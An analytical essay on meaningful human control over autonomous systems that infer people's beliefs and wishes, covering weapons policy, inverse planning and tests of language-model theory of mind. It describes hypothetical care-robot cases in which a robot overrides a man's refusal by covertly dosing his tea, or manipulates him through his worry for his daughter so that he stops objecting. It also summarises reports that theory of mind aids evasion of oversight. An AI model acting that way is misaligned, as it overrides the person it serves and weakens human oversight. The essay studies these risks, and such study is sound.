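# Meaningful human control over autonomous systems that model human mental states

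## Human control and machines that model minds

Human control over an autonomous system is meaningful when people actually direct what the system does and can fairly answer for it. Campaigners coined the phrase "meaningful human control" for weapons, but the problem also arises with robot carers and software assistants. These systems often have no exact order to carry out, so they have to work out what somebody wants. To do that, they need a model of what the person believes, wishes for and is about to do. Such a model predicts some of the person's behaviour and leaves out or distorts the rest. This raises the question of whether people can lose control of a system that acts on partial understanding, and what could prevent it.

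### The weapons debate

In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence published a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft. It described a drone that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" from there to letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of humanitarian law. Meanwhile, ministers assured Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36, a British campaign group, compared the two positions in *Killer Robots* (2013). It objected that "human control" alone rules out almost nothing, because somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, even for a weapon that then picks its own targets.

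So the group asked for *meaningful* human control over each individual attack. The planners need to know the target area, why the system has proposed a particular object, and what the weapon will do in that area. A person has to start the attack by a positive act, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to be accountable for what follows. The group released the paper on 23 April 2013, the day it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as it announced in *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013).

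The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, credited Article 36 with coining it and reported that many states had welcomed it at a meeting of experts that May. It appealed partly because people could agree on the words while disagreeing about what they meant. Some wanted control over the weapon system, some over its critical functions (selecting and attacking targets), and some over each attack. They also disagreed about whether a person has to make every critical decision, or whether designers can build enough control into a reliable and predictable machine that nobody needs to approve each shot. Article 36 (2015) told members of Parliament in a briefing that, at a minimum, control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs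 them to.

One reason to insist on human control is that the laws of war require judgement. Article 36 argues that whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain is a moral decision that software testing cannot settle. The other reason is that someone should be fairly answerable for serious wrongs. If an attack has effects that the commander neither intended nor could have foreseen, blaming the commander seems unfair, the designers may have done careful work, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Philosophers call this lack of anyone to hold responsible the responsibility gap.

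In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), a reply to a parliamentary committee on AI in weapons, the UK government held that accountability can never pass to a machine. This rules out blaming the machine but does not establish which person is responsible. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to the same committee, Enemark pointed out that an institution can always name somebody in advance, but that this does not help if the person could neither understand the system nor step in. Blaming such a person makes them a scapegoat and leaves the real source of the wrong unaddressed. Control and fair blame therefore depend on each other, and philosophers have tried to capture them in two conditions, *tracking* (the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and facts) and *tracing* (its behaviour leads back to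 somebody who understands the system and their own responsibility for it).

Enemark also gives a good example of why limits alone are not control. The Harpy is a munition that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then crashes into it. Its makers limit where and for how long it can operate. But if people unexpectedly walk up to the radar, the Harpy apparently cannot call off the attack, so it can stay within those limits and still fail to respond to something a decent commander would care about.

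### From orders to intentions

A weapon like the Harpy doesn't need to model what its user is thinking, because the target type and boundaries already express the user's intention. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, described technology in general as a tool for turning a user's intent into outcomes in a particular context, and concluded that the user has to understand the outcome sought, the technology and the context. They added that if the user's goal changes, control requires the system to align with the new goal. A user can realign a simple tool by resetting it, but when a system infers the goal, the outcome depends on a guess about the user.

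British military doctrine, as set out in the Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), describes an autonomous system as one that "is capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The system uses that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. An *automated* system, by contrast, follows preset rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous aircraft's overall activity would be predictable, but its individual actions might not be.

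Critics disliked this unusual definition. Since 2012 the United States has counted a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Enemark observed that the American definition covers some existing weapons, while the British one seems to cover only some highly sophisticated future AI, which makes it easy to promise not to build autonomous weapons. Army Technology reported that Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics, similarly objected to requiring that a weapon be "aware and show intention". The ministry has since withdrawn *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* in favour of a general doctrine on air power. In 2024 the UK government declined to adopt any official definition of autonomous weapons because it worried that campaigners would use one as the starting point for a ban, but it kept its commitment to meaningful human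 control.

I think the definition, as weapons policy, set the bar conveniently high, but it contains a sound idea. The less a person spells out, the more a system has to fill in from its own understanding of what the person means. The definition does not specify what would count as understanding what a person means.

### Following a belief without understanding it

Psychologists call this capacity *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and intentions to others and to predict from these what they will do. The standard test is the false-belief task. A boy called Maxi puts something away and leaves the room, and somebody moves it while he is out. The child being tested is asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. To answer correctly, the child has to point to where Maxi thinks the object is, rather than where it actually is. Maxi's belief has to be false, because if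 it were true, the child could answer correctly just by knowing where the object is.

Children take years to become good at reasoning about beliefs, and their progress correlates with their language and self-control. Yet infants seem to pass a nonverbal test of this reasoning. In an experiment by Onishi and Baillargeon, an adult watched a piece of melon go into one box and was away when it moved to another. The infants' looking times suggested that they expected the adult to reach into the first box. In *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, Butterfill and Apperly (2013) asked what mental abilities could let an infant or a chimpanzee succeed at such tasks without the concept of belief.

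They start from an analogy. Someone who knows nothing about toxins can still avoid poisonous food by avoiding food that smells foul. Her behaviour follows toxicity, within limits, though all that she represents is odour. Might belief have something like an odour? (Their own word for this is "tracking", which is not the tracking of the control theorists.)

The construction has four steps. First, the observer sees bodily movements as directed to goals, which requires a notion of what the movements function to bring about but not of intention. The second step is *encountering*. An agent encounters an object if it is near enough, in the light and not behind a barrier, and she cannot act on an object she has never encountered. The third is *registration*, a relation between an agent, an object and a place. She registers the object at the place where she last encountered it. The registration is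 correct if the object is still there, and she will succeed in getting the object only if her registration is correct. The fourth step treats registration as a cause of action, so that she will act as if the object were where she registers it. The adult registers the melon in the first box, so she will reach into the first box. The observer can predict this, and so pass the test, without representing a belief.

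Registration would also explain some competitive behaviour in chimpanzees. Hare, Call and Tomasello let a low-ranking chimpanzee watch while a dominant rival saw food being hidden in one place but did not see it moved to another. The low-ranking chimpanzee went for the food more often than when the rival had seen the move. Butterfill and Apperly claim only that a creature could rely on registration in this way, not that infants or chimpanzees do.

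The method has a logical limit. If Mitch registers ⟨Charly, Baltimore⟩ and Charly is in fact Samantha, then he also registers ⟨Samantha, Baltimore⟩, because registration is a relation to the person herself, whatever name she goes by. But Mitch can believe that Charly is in Baltimore without believing that Samantha is, and he may keep searching for Samantha elsewhere. An observer that tracks only what he registers cannot make sense of that search. More practice with melons in boxes would not help, because those cases do not distinguish registration from belief.

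This limit could matter for a machine such as a home-care robot that looks after an old man living alone. Suppose the robot tracks his beliefs in this relational way, with registration extended from places to other properties, as Butterfill and Apperly allow. The robot moves his glasses and correctly predicts that he will look for them in the old place. Then he takes two paracetamol for a headache. An hour later he asks for the Panadol, which is a brand of paracetamol, but he thinks it is a different drug. In the robot's model, registering the paracetamol as taken is the same as registering the Panadol as taken, so the robot interprets his request as an informed wish for a second dose. With this partial understanding, the robot can predict much of what he does and still miss the false belief that could lead him to take a second dose too soon.

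### Three ways of losing control

An autonomous system needs some model of people to serve their intentions. Without one, a robot could not tell that a man is looking for his glasses, let alone help him find them. But the same model that lets it predict where he will look also lets it predict when he will object, when he will be asleep, and which way of asking a question will get a yes.

Anticipating people also does not require a deep understanding of them. Butterfill and Apperly define a theory of mind *ability* as one that brings benefits by exploiting or influencing facts about other minds. They imagine a thief, Hannah, who steals only when she cannot see the other person's eyes. She escapes detection because people cannot see her at those moments, but she needs no concept of seeing. A system could in principle evade an overseer with equally little understanding.

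The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists theory of mind, "the ability to infer and predict people's beliefs, motives, and reasoning", among the capabilities relevant to loss of control. The same table includes deception, situational awareness (a system's use of information about itself and its setting) and the evasion of oversight. The worry is that these capabilities together could allow a system to disable oversight or hide harmful behaviour. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also included theory of mind among its "control-undermining capabilities". Neither list measures how much theory of mind contributes to the risk. The 2026 table concerns what that edition calls active loss of control, in which a system undermines the measures meant to contain it, as distinct from passive loss, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily. The Panadol case fits neither description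 well, because the robot did not undermine any such measures and the man gave it a clear instruction.

The robot example also illustrates a finer division of roles. The robot can act at once or ask first, and the man can stop it with a word or a switch. He is the *controller*, the person whose reasons the system ought to follow. A nurse who reads the robot's log each morning and can also halt it is an *overseer*, someone whose job is to watch and step in. In other settings, one person may be both.

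The Panadol case is an example of *misreading*, in which the system acts on a wrong picture of what the controller wants. The robot did what he asked, but he did not meaningfully direct the outcome, because he did not intend to take a double dose. Asking him first ("that's the same drug, do you want more?") would have caught the error. But a robot that asks only when its model registers doubt will not ask here, because the model does not account for the mistake he is making.

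In *overriding*, the system receives a correction but ignores it because its model supposedly predicts the controller's wishes better than the correction does. Suppose the man usually takes a heart tablet after supper, but tonight he pushes it away and says no. Months of records show him taking it, and complaining the next day whenever he has missed one. The robot weighs the refusal against the records, attributes the refusal to tiredness, and crushes the tablet into his tea. This is harder to condemn than a plain malfunction because the robot might be right about what he will wish in the morning. But if its model of him is wrong, the robot has discarded the best evidence of the error, which was his refusal.

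With *influence*, the system changes the controller's beliefs or wishes so that no correction comes, which leaves no refusal to ignore. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats *persuasion*, the ability to influence people and change their minds, as one of the properties relevant to losing control. Suppose the robot has records of the man giving way whenever it mentions how much his daughter worries. It mentions her most evenings, and by spring he asks for the tablet himself. The robot still asks first. The switch still works, but he never touches it, and the nurse logs him as contented. A nurse who explained what the tablet is for would also be changing his mind, and nobody would call that a loss of control, so whether control is lost depends largely on how his mind is changed. The robot needs to have learned only which words work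 on him. It may have no information that he first refused the tablet because it made him dizzy.

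## How a machine infers what a person believes and wants

A home-care robot cannot observe what a man wants, so it has to infer this from actions it can observe, such as opening a drawer or pushing away a tablet. The best-developed method for doing so is *inverse planning*. It reverses ordinary planning, which starts from a goal and produces actions, by starting from a person's actions and inferring which goals and beliefs would have made them sensible.

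### Planning in reverse

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, introduce the idea with the example of a woman who is walking down a street, suddenly stops, and runs back the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, she may have had a letter to post and just posted it, or she may simply move erratically. Her movements fit all three explanations, so an observer can choose between them only by assuming something about how people turn wishes into actions. The usual assumption is that people act more or less rationally, given what they believe. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) describes this assumption as what makes the inference possible, since any action has infinitely many possible explanations.

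The observer first needs a model of the situation: which actions are open to the person, what each would lead to and what it would cost. For each candidate goal and belief, a planning algorithm then calculates the value of each action. Baker and colleagues worked with simple mazes in which every step costs a little until the agent arrives, so the most valuable actions are those on a short route to the goal. People don't always take the best action, so a noisy-choice rule turns the values into probabilities:

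P(action | goal, belief) = exp(β × value of the action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

Here exp is the exponential function, and β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Bayes' rule then reverses the prediction:

P(goal, belief | action) ∝ P(action | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

The last factor is the *prior*, the probability of each combination of goal and belief before the person acts. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer computes the right-hand side for every combination, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. For a series of actions, the observer multiplies in a factor for each step. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives this longer version, in which the person's beliefs also change as they see more.

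Suppose one drawer contains what a man wants (value 1) and another does not (value 0). With β = 0, he is equally likely to open either. With β at about 2.2, he opens the right one nine times in ten, and with β = 5, more than 99 times in a hundred. The rule also makes larger mistakes less likely than smaller ones. At β = 2.2, doubling the difference in value raises the odds of the better choice from 9:1 to 81:1.

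So β describes somebody who can tell how good each option is, given what he believes, and who misses the best one only by chance. This assumption has a respectable justification. As *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains, the rule is the best policy for an agent that starts out indifferent between its options and has a limited amount of energy, set by β, for finding out which are good. But the rule still treats errors as random, and much human error is not random.

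Inverse planning describes well how people interpret each other's behaviour in simple settings. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of "aliens" moving through mazes towards one of three marked goals, and asked at various points how likely each goal was. The answers closely matched the probabilities calculated by inverse planning, even where they depended on a route the alien had not taken. For example, when an alien walked round a wall instead of through a gap in it, people thought it less likely to be heading for the goal it could have reached faster through the gap.

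### Two drawers

The aliens could see the whole maze, so Baker and colleagues didn't need to represent the aliens' beliefs separately. Their model assumes that the agent's beliefs are true, which they describe as a limiting case of a more general model. When an agent can't see everything relevant, leaving out its beliefs can lead to the opposite conclusion about what it wants.

Suppose the man keeps his keys in drawer A and his umbrella in drawer B. While he is out of the room, the robot sees the cleaner swap them. He comes back and opens drawer A. His two possible goals, getting the keys and getting the umbrella, each have a prior of 0.5, and people open the drawer they think holds what they want with probability 0.9.

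A model that represents the man's goals but not his beliefs treats him as if he knew where everything was. The umbrella is now in drawer A, so under this model he would open that drawer with probability 0.9 if he wanted the umbrella and 0.1 if he wanted the keys. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.45 for the umbrella and 0.05 for the keys. Dividing 0.45 by the total gives a probability of 0.9 that he wants the umbrella.

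A model that includes beliefs represents that he missed the swap and still thinks his keys are in drawer A. He would therefore open A with probability 0.9 if he wanted the keys and 0.1 if he wanted the umbrella. This model infers a probability of 0.9 that he wants the keys.

The partial model is wrong but exactly as confident as the full one. A rule that the machine must ask the man whenever it is less than 80 per cent sure would not help, because both models exceed that threshold. Further observation can make the error worse. If the swap happens every night and he goes to drawer A for his keys every morning, a goals-only model that records just the first drawer he opens multiplies its odds in favour of the umbrella by nine each time. After three mornings the odds are 729 to 1. Statisticians call a model *misspecified* when its assumptions exclude the truth, and more data need not correct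 such a model.

Now suppose the robot has a model with beliefs but cannot tell whether the man overheard the cleaner, and gives that a probability of one half. There are four combinations to consider:

| What he wants | Where he thinks the keys are | Prior | Probability of opening A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | Drawer A | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Keys | Drawer B | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Umbrella | Drawer A | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
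| Umbrella | Drawer B | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The two goals each have a probability of 0.5, so in this case opening the drawer gives the robot no information about what he wants. That is a good reason to ask him. The goals-only model cannot represent this uncertainty because it does not model what he knows.

Researchers have been building models that include an agent's beliefs for some time. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes a later version by Baker and others, from 2017, which infers what an agent has seen, believes and wants together. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) applies this kind of inference to household scenes, and updates the belief attributed to the person depending on whether objects turn up in containers. But a model that includes beliefs may still not represent them in enough detail. In the Panadol case, the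 robot could track where the man thought things were and still miss that he believed one drug was two different drugs.

### What else a model can leave out

A model may also lack *higher-order beliefs*, which are beliefs about beliefs. Suppose the man has noticed that the robot fetches his coat whenever he goes to the drawer with the keys. One evening he wants the coat, so he opens that drawer, relying on what the robot will infer about him. If the model includes his beliefs about drawers but not his beliefs about the robot, it will infer that he wants the keys. His beliefs about the robot may also be badly wrong. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, warns that an elderly person may have no model of how her care robot works, or a completely mistaken one.

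More levels of reasoning about other minds are not always better. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) reports work by de Weerd and colleagues in which reasoning about what others think you think helped in unpredictable negotiations but did harm in simpler ones. Each added level takes more computation, and stopping at the wrong level can produce a false conclusion.

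A wrong account of human error is harder to notice, because it is implicit in β. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tests one such account with a puzzle in which an agent has to collect one of three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one animation, the agent is going for the red gem, uses a key on the first door, and then gets stuck at a second. Human observers recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, even though they could see that it would never get there. The model with the noisy-choice rule shifted its estimate to the yellow gem, the only one still within reach without a key. The rule assumes that the agent has thought through the whole maze, and such an agent would not have wasted the key if it wanted the red gem.

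Alanqary and colleagues' model assumes an agent that plans a few steps ahead, acts and then plans again. The agent can also slip and do something it did not plan. In a second task, spelling words with blocks, it could also muddle its goal and start to build "paer" for "pear". In the gem task, this model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.87, better than any of the alternatives, although simpler models did slightly better on plain slips. It is easy to see why the simple rule fails, since a robot using it would conclude that a man who locked himself out wanted to be outside. The samples were small (18 people for the gems), but a larger sample would not remove that failure.

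*Human irrationality* (2021) compared several kinds of simulated irrational behaviour and found that some made it easier to infer what the agent wanted, as long as the machine had the correct model of that behaviour. Wrongly assuming the noisy-choice rule made the inferences worse, and this effect was much larger than the differences between the kinds of irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted agent walks to a small reward nearby because it cannot see a larger one further away. A machine that assumes the rule infers that the agent doesn't much prefer the larger reward.

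The noisy rule is still better than assuming no error. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a model of perfectly optimal people tolerates no departure from its assumptions, while the noisy rule tolerates many. Choosing β cautiously also helps. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) shows that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of what they really want falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the man knows where his keys are and opens the wrong drawer by accident, the mistake counts against "keys" by 9 to 1 at β = 2.2, and by almost 150 to 1 at β = 5. Assuming a low β makes the machine slower to draw conclusions, which is a reasonable tradeoff when people make mistakes.

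Finally, a model may leave out change over time. Baker and colleagues gave one version of their model a parameter for how likely the agent is to switch goals after each action. If it is zero, the goal never changes and old actions count as much as new ones. If it is one, only the latest action counts. A value of 0.25 best matched people's judgements of the aliens, so people seem to allow for some change of mind. If a robot has months of records of a man taking his tablet, a parameter of zero would lead it to treat tonight's refusal as noise, while a parameter of one would lead it to disregard all those records after a single odd evening.

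All of these models also choose from a list of candidate goals that somebody wrote in advance. If the man opened drawer A to look for a stamp, but stamps are not on the list, the robot will divide all the probability between keys and umbrella. *AutoToM* (2025) tries to loosen such restrictions by automating the design of the model. It proposes a set of mental variables for the situation, runs inverse planning with them, and repeatedly adjusts the model based on how uncertain the inference still is. This could add beliefs that a designer forgot to include, but the system still has to detect that something is missing.

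### Simulation, learning and language models

Inverse planning relies on a theory of how people act, written down in advance. Another way to predict what someone will do is to imagine being in their place, and Winfield built robots that do something like this. Each robot contains a simulator of itself and its surroundings, which he calls a consequence engine. The robot tries out its possible next actions in the simulator, then picks one to carry out. According to *Experiments in artificial culture*, a later account of this design, the robot typically tests 30 actions, looks ten seconds ahead for each, and repeats the cycle every half second.

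In one experiment, a robot with a consequence engine had to get down a corridor past five other robots that stood in for people. It assumed that each would keep going in the same direction unless something was in the way. With this very crude model, the robot took a slightly longer route, but the chance of another robot coming too close fell to zero. When two robots with consequence engines approached each other, each predicted that the other would go straight on. They usually passed without trouble, but in one run out of five both turned the same way and kept sidestepping into each other's path, as people sometimes do on pavements.

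Most of these robots simulated only themselves and used a simple rule for other agents. The exception was an imitation experiment, in which one robot watched another take a detour and simulated the ways it could have reached the same place itself. If the direct path was free, it inferred that the detour was part of the goal and copied it. If an obstacle blocked the direct path, it ignored the detour and went straight to the end point. This is a form of inverse planning in which the robot uses its own controller to model the other, and it worked because the two robots were of the same kind. Winfield acknowledges that a robot that can predict its own behaviour cannot necessarily predict that of a very different agent, such as a human.

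A machine can also learn its model of others from examples. In an early attempt, *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a neural network, ToMnet, to predict the behaviour of many simulated agents. The network's weights came to encode what the agents had in common, which the paper calls a general theory of mind. From a few observations of a new agent, the network also formed a short numerical summary of what made that agent different. It learned to predict agents with false beliefs about their surroundings, although nobody had programmed it to represent beliefs. Learning from examples avoids having to choose a β by hand, but the network's assumptions about error come from whatever agents it trained on and are spread across its weights, where a designer cannot easily read them.

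*MetaMind* (2026) combines learning with self-simulation. An agent learns to infer goals and beliefs from its own behaviour, then applies this to the actions of others. This avoids the need for data on what other agents believe, but it works only to the extent that they resemble the agent doing the inferring.

Language models have mostly taken over parts of the older calculation. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) starts from a verbal description of a scene and runs inverse planning on a formal version of it. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot build something together, but the robot doesn't know what the person's target looks like. A language model predicts what the person would do for each possible target, and a second step compares these predictions with what the person did to calculate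 a probability for each target. The robot uses these probabilities for planning and conversation. The method still follows Bayes' rule, but the language model's predictions replace the explicit rule about rational choice. They probably account for many ordinary human mistakes that β does not, though how the model produces them is much harder to inspect than an explicit rule.

With so many constructions in use, a common definition of the goal would help. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026), a preprint from June, proposes one. It defines machine theory of mind as the problem of learning a mapping *f* that takes an agent and its environment and returns a model *m*. The model takes the environment and returns "insights" about the agent, such as its intention, next decision or emotional state. In a second version, *f* changes over time and can apply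 to whole classes of agents, so a machine could start with a stereotype and later form a model of a particular person.

The definition covers everything described above but sets no standard of accuracy, so even the goals-only model with its confident "umbrella" satisfies it. The eight principles that go with the definition are more useful for spotting partial understanding. They require, among other things, continual updating, higher-order beliefs, an explicit treatment of uncertainty and active attempts to resolve ambiguity. Cuzzolin finds that most existing work neglects continual updating. Another principle recommends that a machine without enough evidence start by using its own thinking process to simulate others. This seems risky for machines that deal with people, because a robot's thinking may be a poor first guess at how an old man thinks.

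### Telling wishes from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that even a machine that can model beliefs, higher-order beliefs and errors cannot learn from behaviour alone both what a person wants and how they fall short of it, however long it observes them.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person in two parts. The *reward function* R represents what the person wants by giving a number to every action in every situation. The *planner* p turns those wants into behaviour, and includes biases, forgetfulness and lack of foresight. Together they produce the person's *policy* π, which is what the person would do in every situation, so that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann then make the machine's task as easy as possible by assuming that it is given π exactly, so it only has to find the right p and R.

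A machine cannot infer what a person wants from behavior alone, because for any policy (everything the person would do) and any reward function (what the person wants), there is a planner that turns one into the other. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy. A man who opens drawer A may want his keys and be competent at getting them. He may also want to avoid his keys and be bad at avoiding them, or want nothing and open drawers by reflex. More observation would not help, since the result holds even if the machine knows everything he would do. A machine that doesn't know the reward function also risks a serious mistake, because whatever it does, there is some reward function under which its choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

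Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out these silly alternatives. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. If a planner p and a reward function R fit the behaviour, applying p to R yields π in one short step, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. But a program that produces π needs very little extra code to produce some silly pairs. One pair combines a planner that always outputs π with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that chooses the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else, which implies that the person never makes a mistake. Both pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.

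Every sensible explanation of a person's behaviour also has an opposite that fits equally well. If we take the correct planner and reward function, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse them back, the behaviour is identical and the program is hardly longer. A preference for simpler programs therefore cannot distinguish a man who pursues what he wants fairly sensibly from one who wants the exact opposite and acts against those wants.

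The results assume a "reasonable" programming language, since anyone could invent one in which the right answer is very short. Nobody has defined "reasonable" precisely. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones, because it would have to include much detail about human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The mirror-image result does not need this argument, and it is a serious problem by itself.

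Yet people work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not drawn from observation, about which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*, and the proposed replies to their result are different ways of giving a machine these assumptions.

One proposal is to assume that people are close to noisily rational. The machine starts from the noisy-choice rule and lets a more flexible planner adapt to the errors it observes. This assumption rules out a person who gets everything backwards, because such a person is far from rational. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) presents a related model that allows for systematic errors and adapts to the individual over a short episode. In the paper's experiments, the model predicted human behaviour better than the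 noisy-choice rule did, but the paper left its use for inferring wishes to later work.

Another proposal is to learn what mistakes people make on tasks where the machine already knows what they want, and apply this to other tasks. Choices alone cannot determine even β, because doubling β and halving all the values leaves every predicted choice the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a calibration task with known rewards. This approach assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes when it matters as they do in the calibration task.

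Armstrong and Mindermann themselves sketch a third option, which is to look inside the decision process. Suppose Alice is playing poker with Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want his money and have calculated that her cards are probably better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confident manner that he will win. She acts the same way in both cases, but she decides by examining her cards in the first and by examining Bob in the second. If we could read her decision procedure, we could tell whether she wants to win or lose. To do this with a human being, we would first have to know what her brain states represent.

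Cuzzolin recommends that when a machine cannot tell which of two wishes explains what somebody did, it should ask them which. This is often the best thing to do in practice, but the result still applies, because π covers everything a person would do, including what they would say. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values vary with something as trivial as the order of the questions. If the man says that he doesn't want the tablet, the robot still has to assume that he knows what he wants and is reporting it truthfully. That is usually a good assumption, but a designer has to supply it.

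## How well current AI systems understand people

Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns what any machine could learn from behaviour alone. To test how well existing machines understand people, researchers ask a machine what somebody believes or will do next. Most recent tests involve large language models, which gain some ability to reason about people as they learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of text.

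### From popcorn to faux pas

A typical test is a short story with a question. In one version of the false-belief task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, and the model has to say what she thinks it contains. Higher-order tasks involve one person's beliefs about what another person thinks. For example, if Sam's brother swapped the label to fool her, the model might have to say what he expects her to think. In faux pas tests, someone makes a hurtful remark, and the model has to work out both that the remark hurt and that the speaker didn't know it would.

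GPT-4 did well on early tests of theory of mind. Kosinski gave false-belief tasks to 11 models, and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*). A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis had written forty new tasks for the study, so the model could not simply have memorised them (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). In 2024 Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on most of them, including tests of false beliefs and irony, but much worse at recognising faux pas.

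Ullman had already shown in 2023 that a small change to a test could undo such successes. When he made Sam's bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe the label. The model's answer seemed to follow a familiar story rather than what Sam could see.

Later findings made this less clear-cut. Strachan and colleagues found that people also did worse on altered tasks like these, though still better than the models. According to Keller and Eisenmann, Pi and colleagues found in 2025 that many of the models' mistakes came from failing to infer that "transparent" meant Sam could see the contents. Many of these mistakes disappeared when the story said so explicitly. This helps explain the failure, but a system that misjudges what a person can see will still be wrong about what that person believes, however well it reasons about beliefs.

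### Matching answers and matching reasoning

Hu and colleagues think that researchers who disagree about whether AI models have theory of mind have often been answering different questions. Those who credit models with it mostly rely on evidence that models infer the same mental states from an action as people do. Their critics mostly want to know whether models reach those answers by the same process as people. Both can be right, because different processes can produce the same answers. A table of products, for example, gives the same answers as long multiplication for every pair of numbers it contains.

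The difference matters for control because a deployed system will face situations that no test included. Someone who can multiply can handle a pair of numbers missing from the table of products. Hu and colleagues therefore favour tests that are built around a proposed process, such as inverse planning, and that vary the situation while keeping the principle the same.

A model can pass even a sensible test without reasoning about what people believe. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model may correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen, but only because forks are usually kept there. Developers may also train a model on the exact examples it failed, which improves its score without improving its reasoning. A wrong answer isn't always a sign of poor reasoning either. One version of the transparent-bag story adds that Sam can't smell or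 taste the contents. Readers generally assume that a writer mentions details for a reason, so they may conclude that Sam has to rely on the label. Hu and colleagues recommend using control questions and comparing models with actual human scores, because people also get some of these items wrong.

We can also ask too much of a machine's reasoning. In *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025) list four misconceptions: that theory of mind is a single module, that every social interaction needs an advanced form of it, that it is the same in everyone, and that current systems already have it. In their example, someone who opens a door for a colleague may have worked out what she wants or may just always open doors, and an observer could not tell which. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) similarly distinguishes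 associative from causal styles of theory of mind, and suggests that the causal style takes much more effort.

AI systems can predict people quite well from patterns in human behavior. Maia, a chess program trained on human games, correctly predicts a player's next move about half the time in positions with several sensible options, without an explicit model of the player's thoughts. People also rely on habit for most of the day, but van der Meulen and colleagues describe them as watching for signs that the habit no longer fits and thinking harder when it doesn't. A home-care robot could reasonably rely on routine in the same way, provided it can detect when the routine has stopped working.

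### Stating a belief and using it

A home-care robot also has to use what it infers about a person without being asked about it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The model has to answer three questions. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? If she paid, was that reasonable?

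Language models wrote the stories, and the researchers kept only those that three human checkers all accepted. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The researchers have tested 21 models, of which GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Awareness (%) | Behaviour (%) | Judgement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
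| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Every model in the table nearly always answers correctly that Mary doesn't know about the mould. But most of them often predict that she will report it, and judge her unreasonable for paying. Gu and colleagues report that people are more consistent across the three questions.

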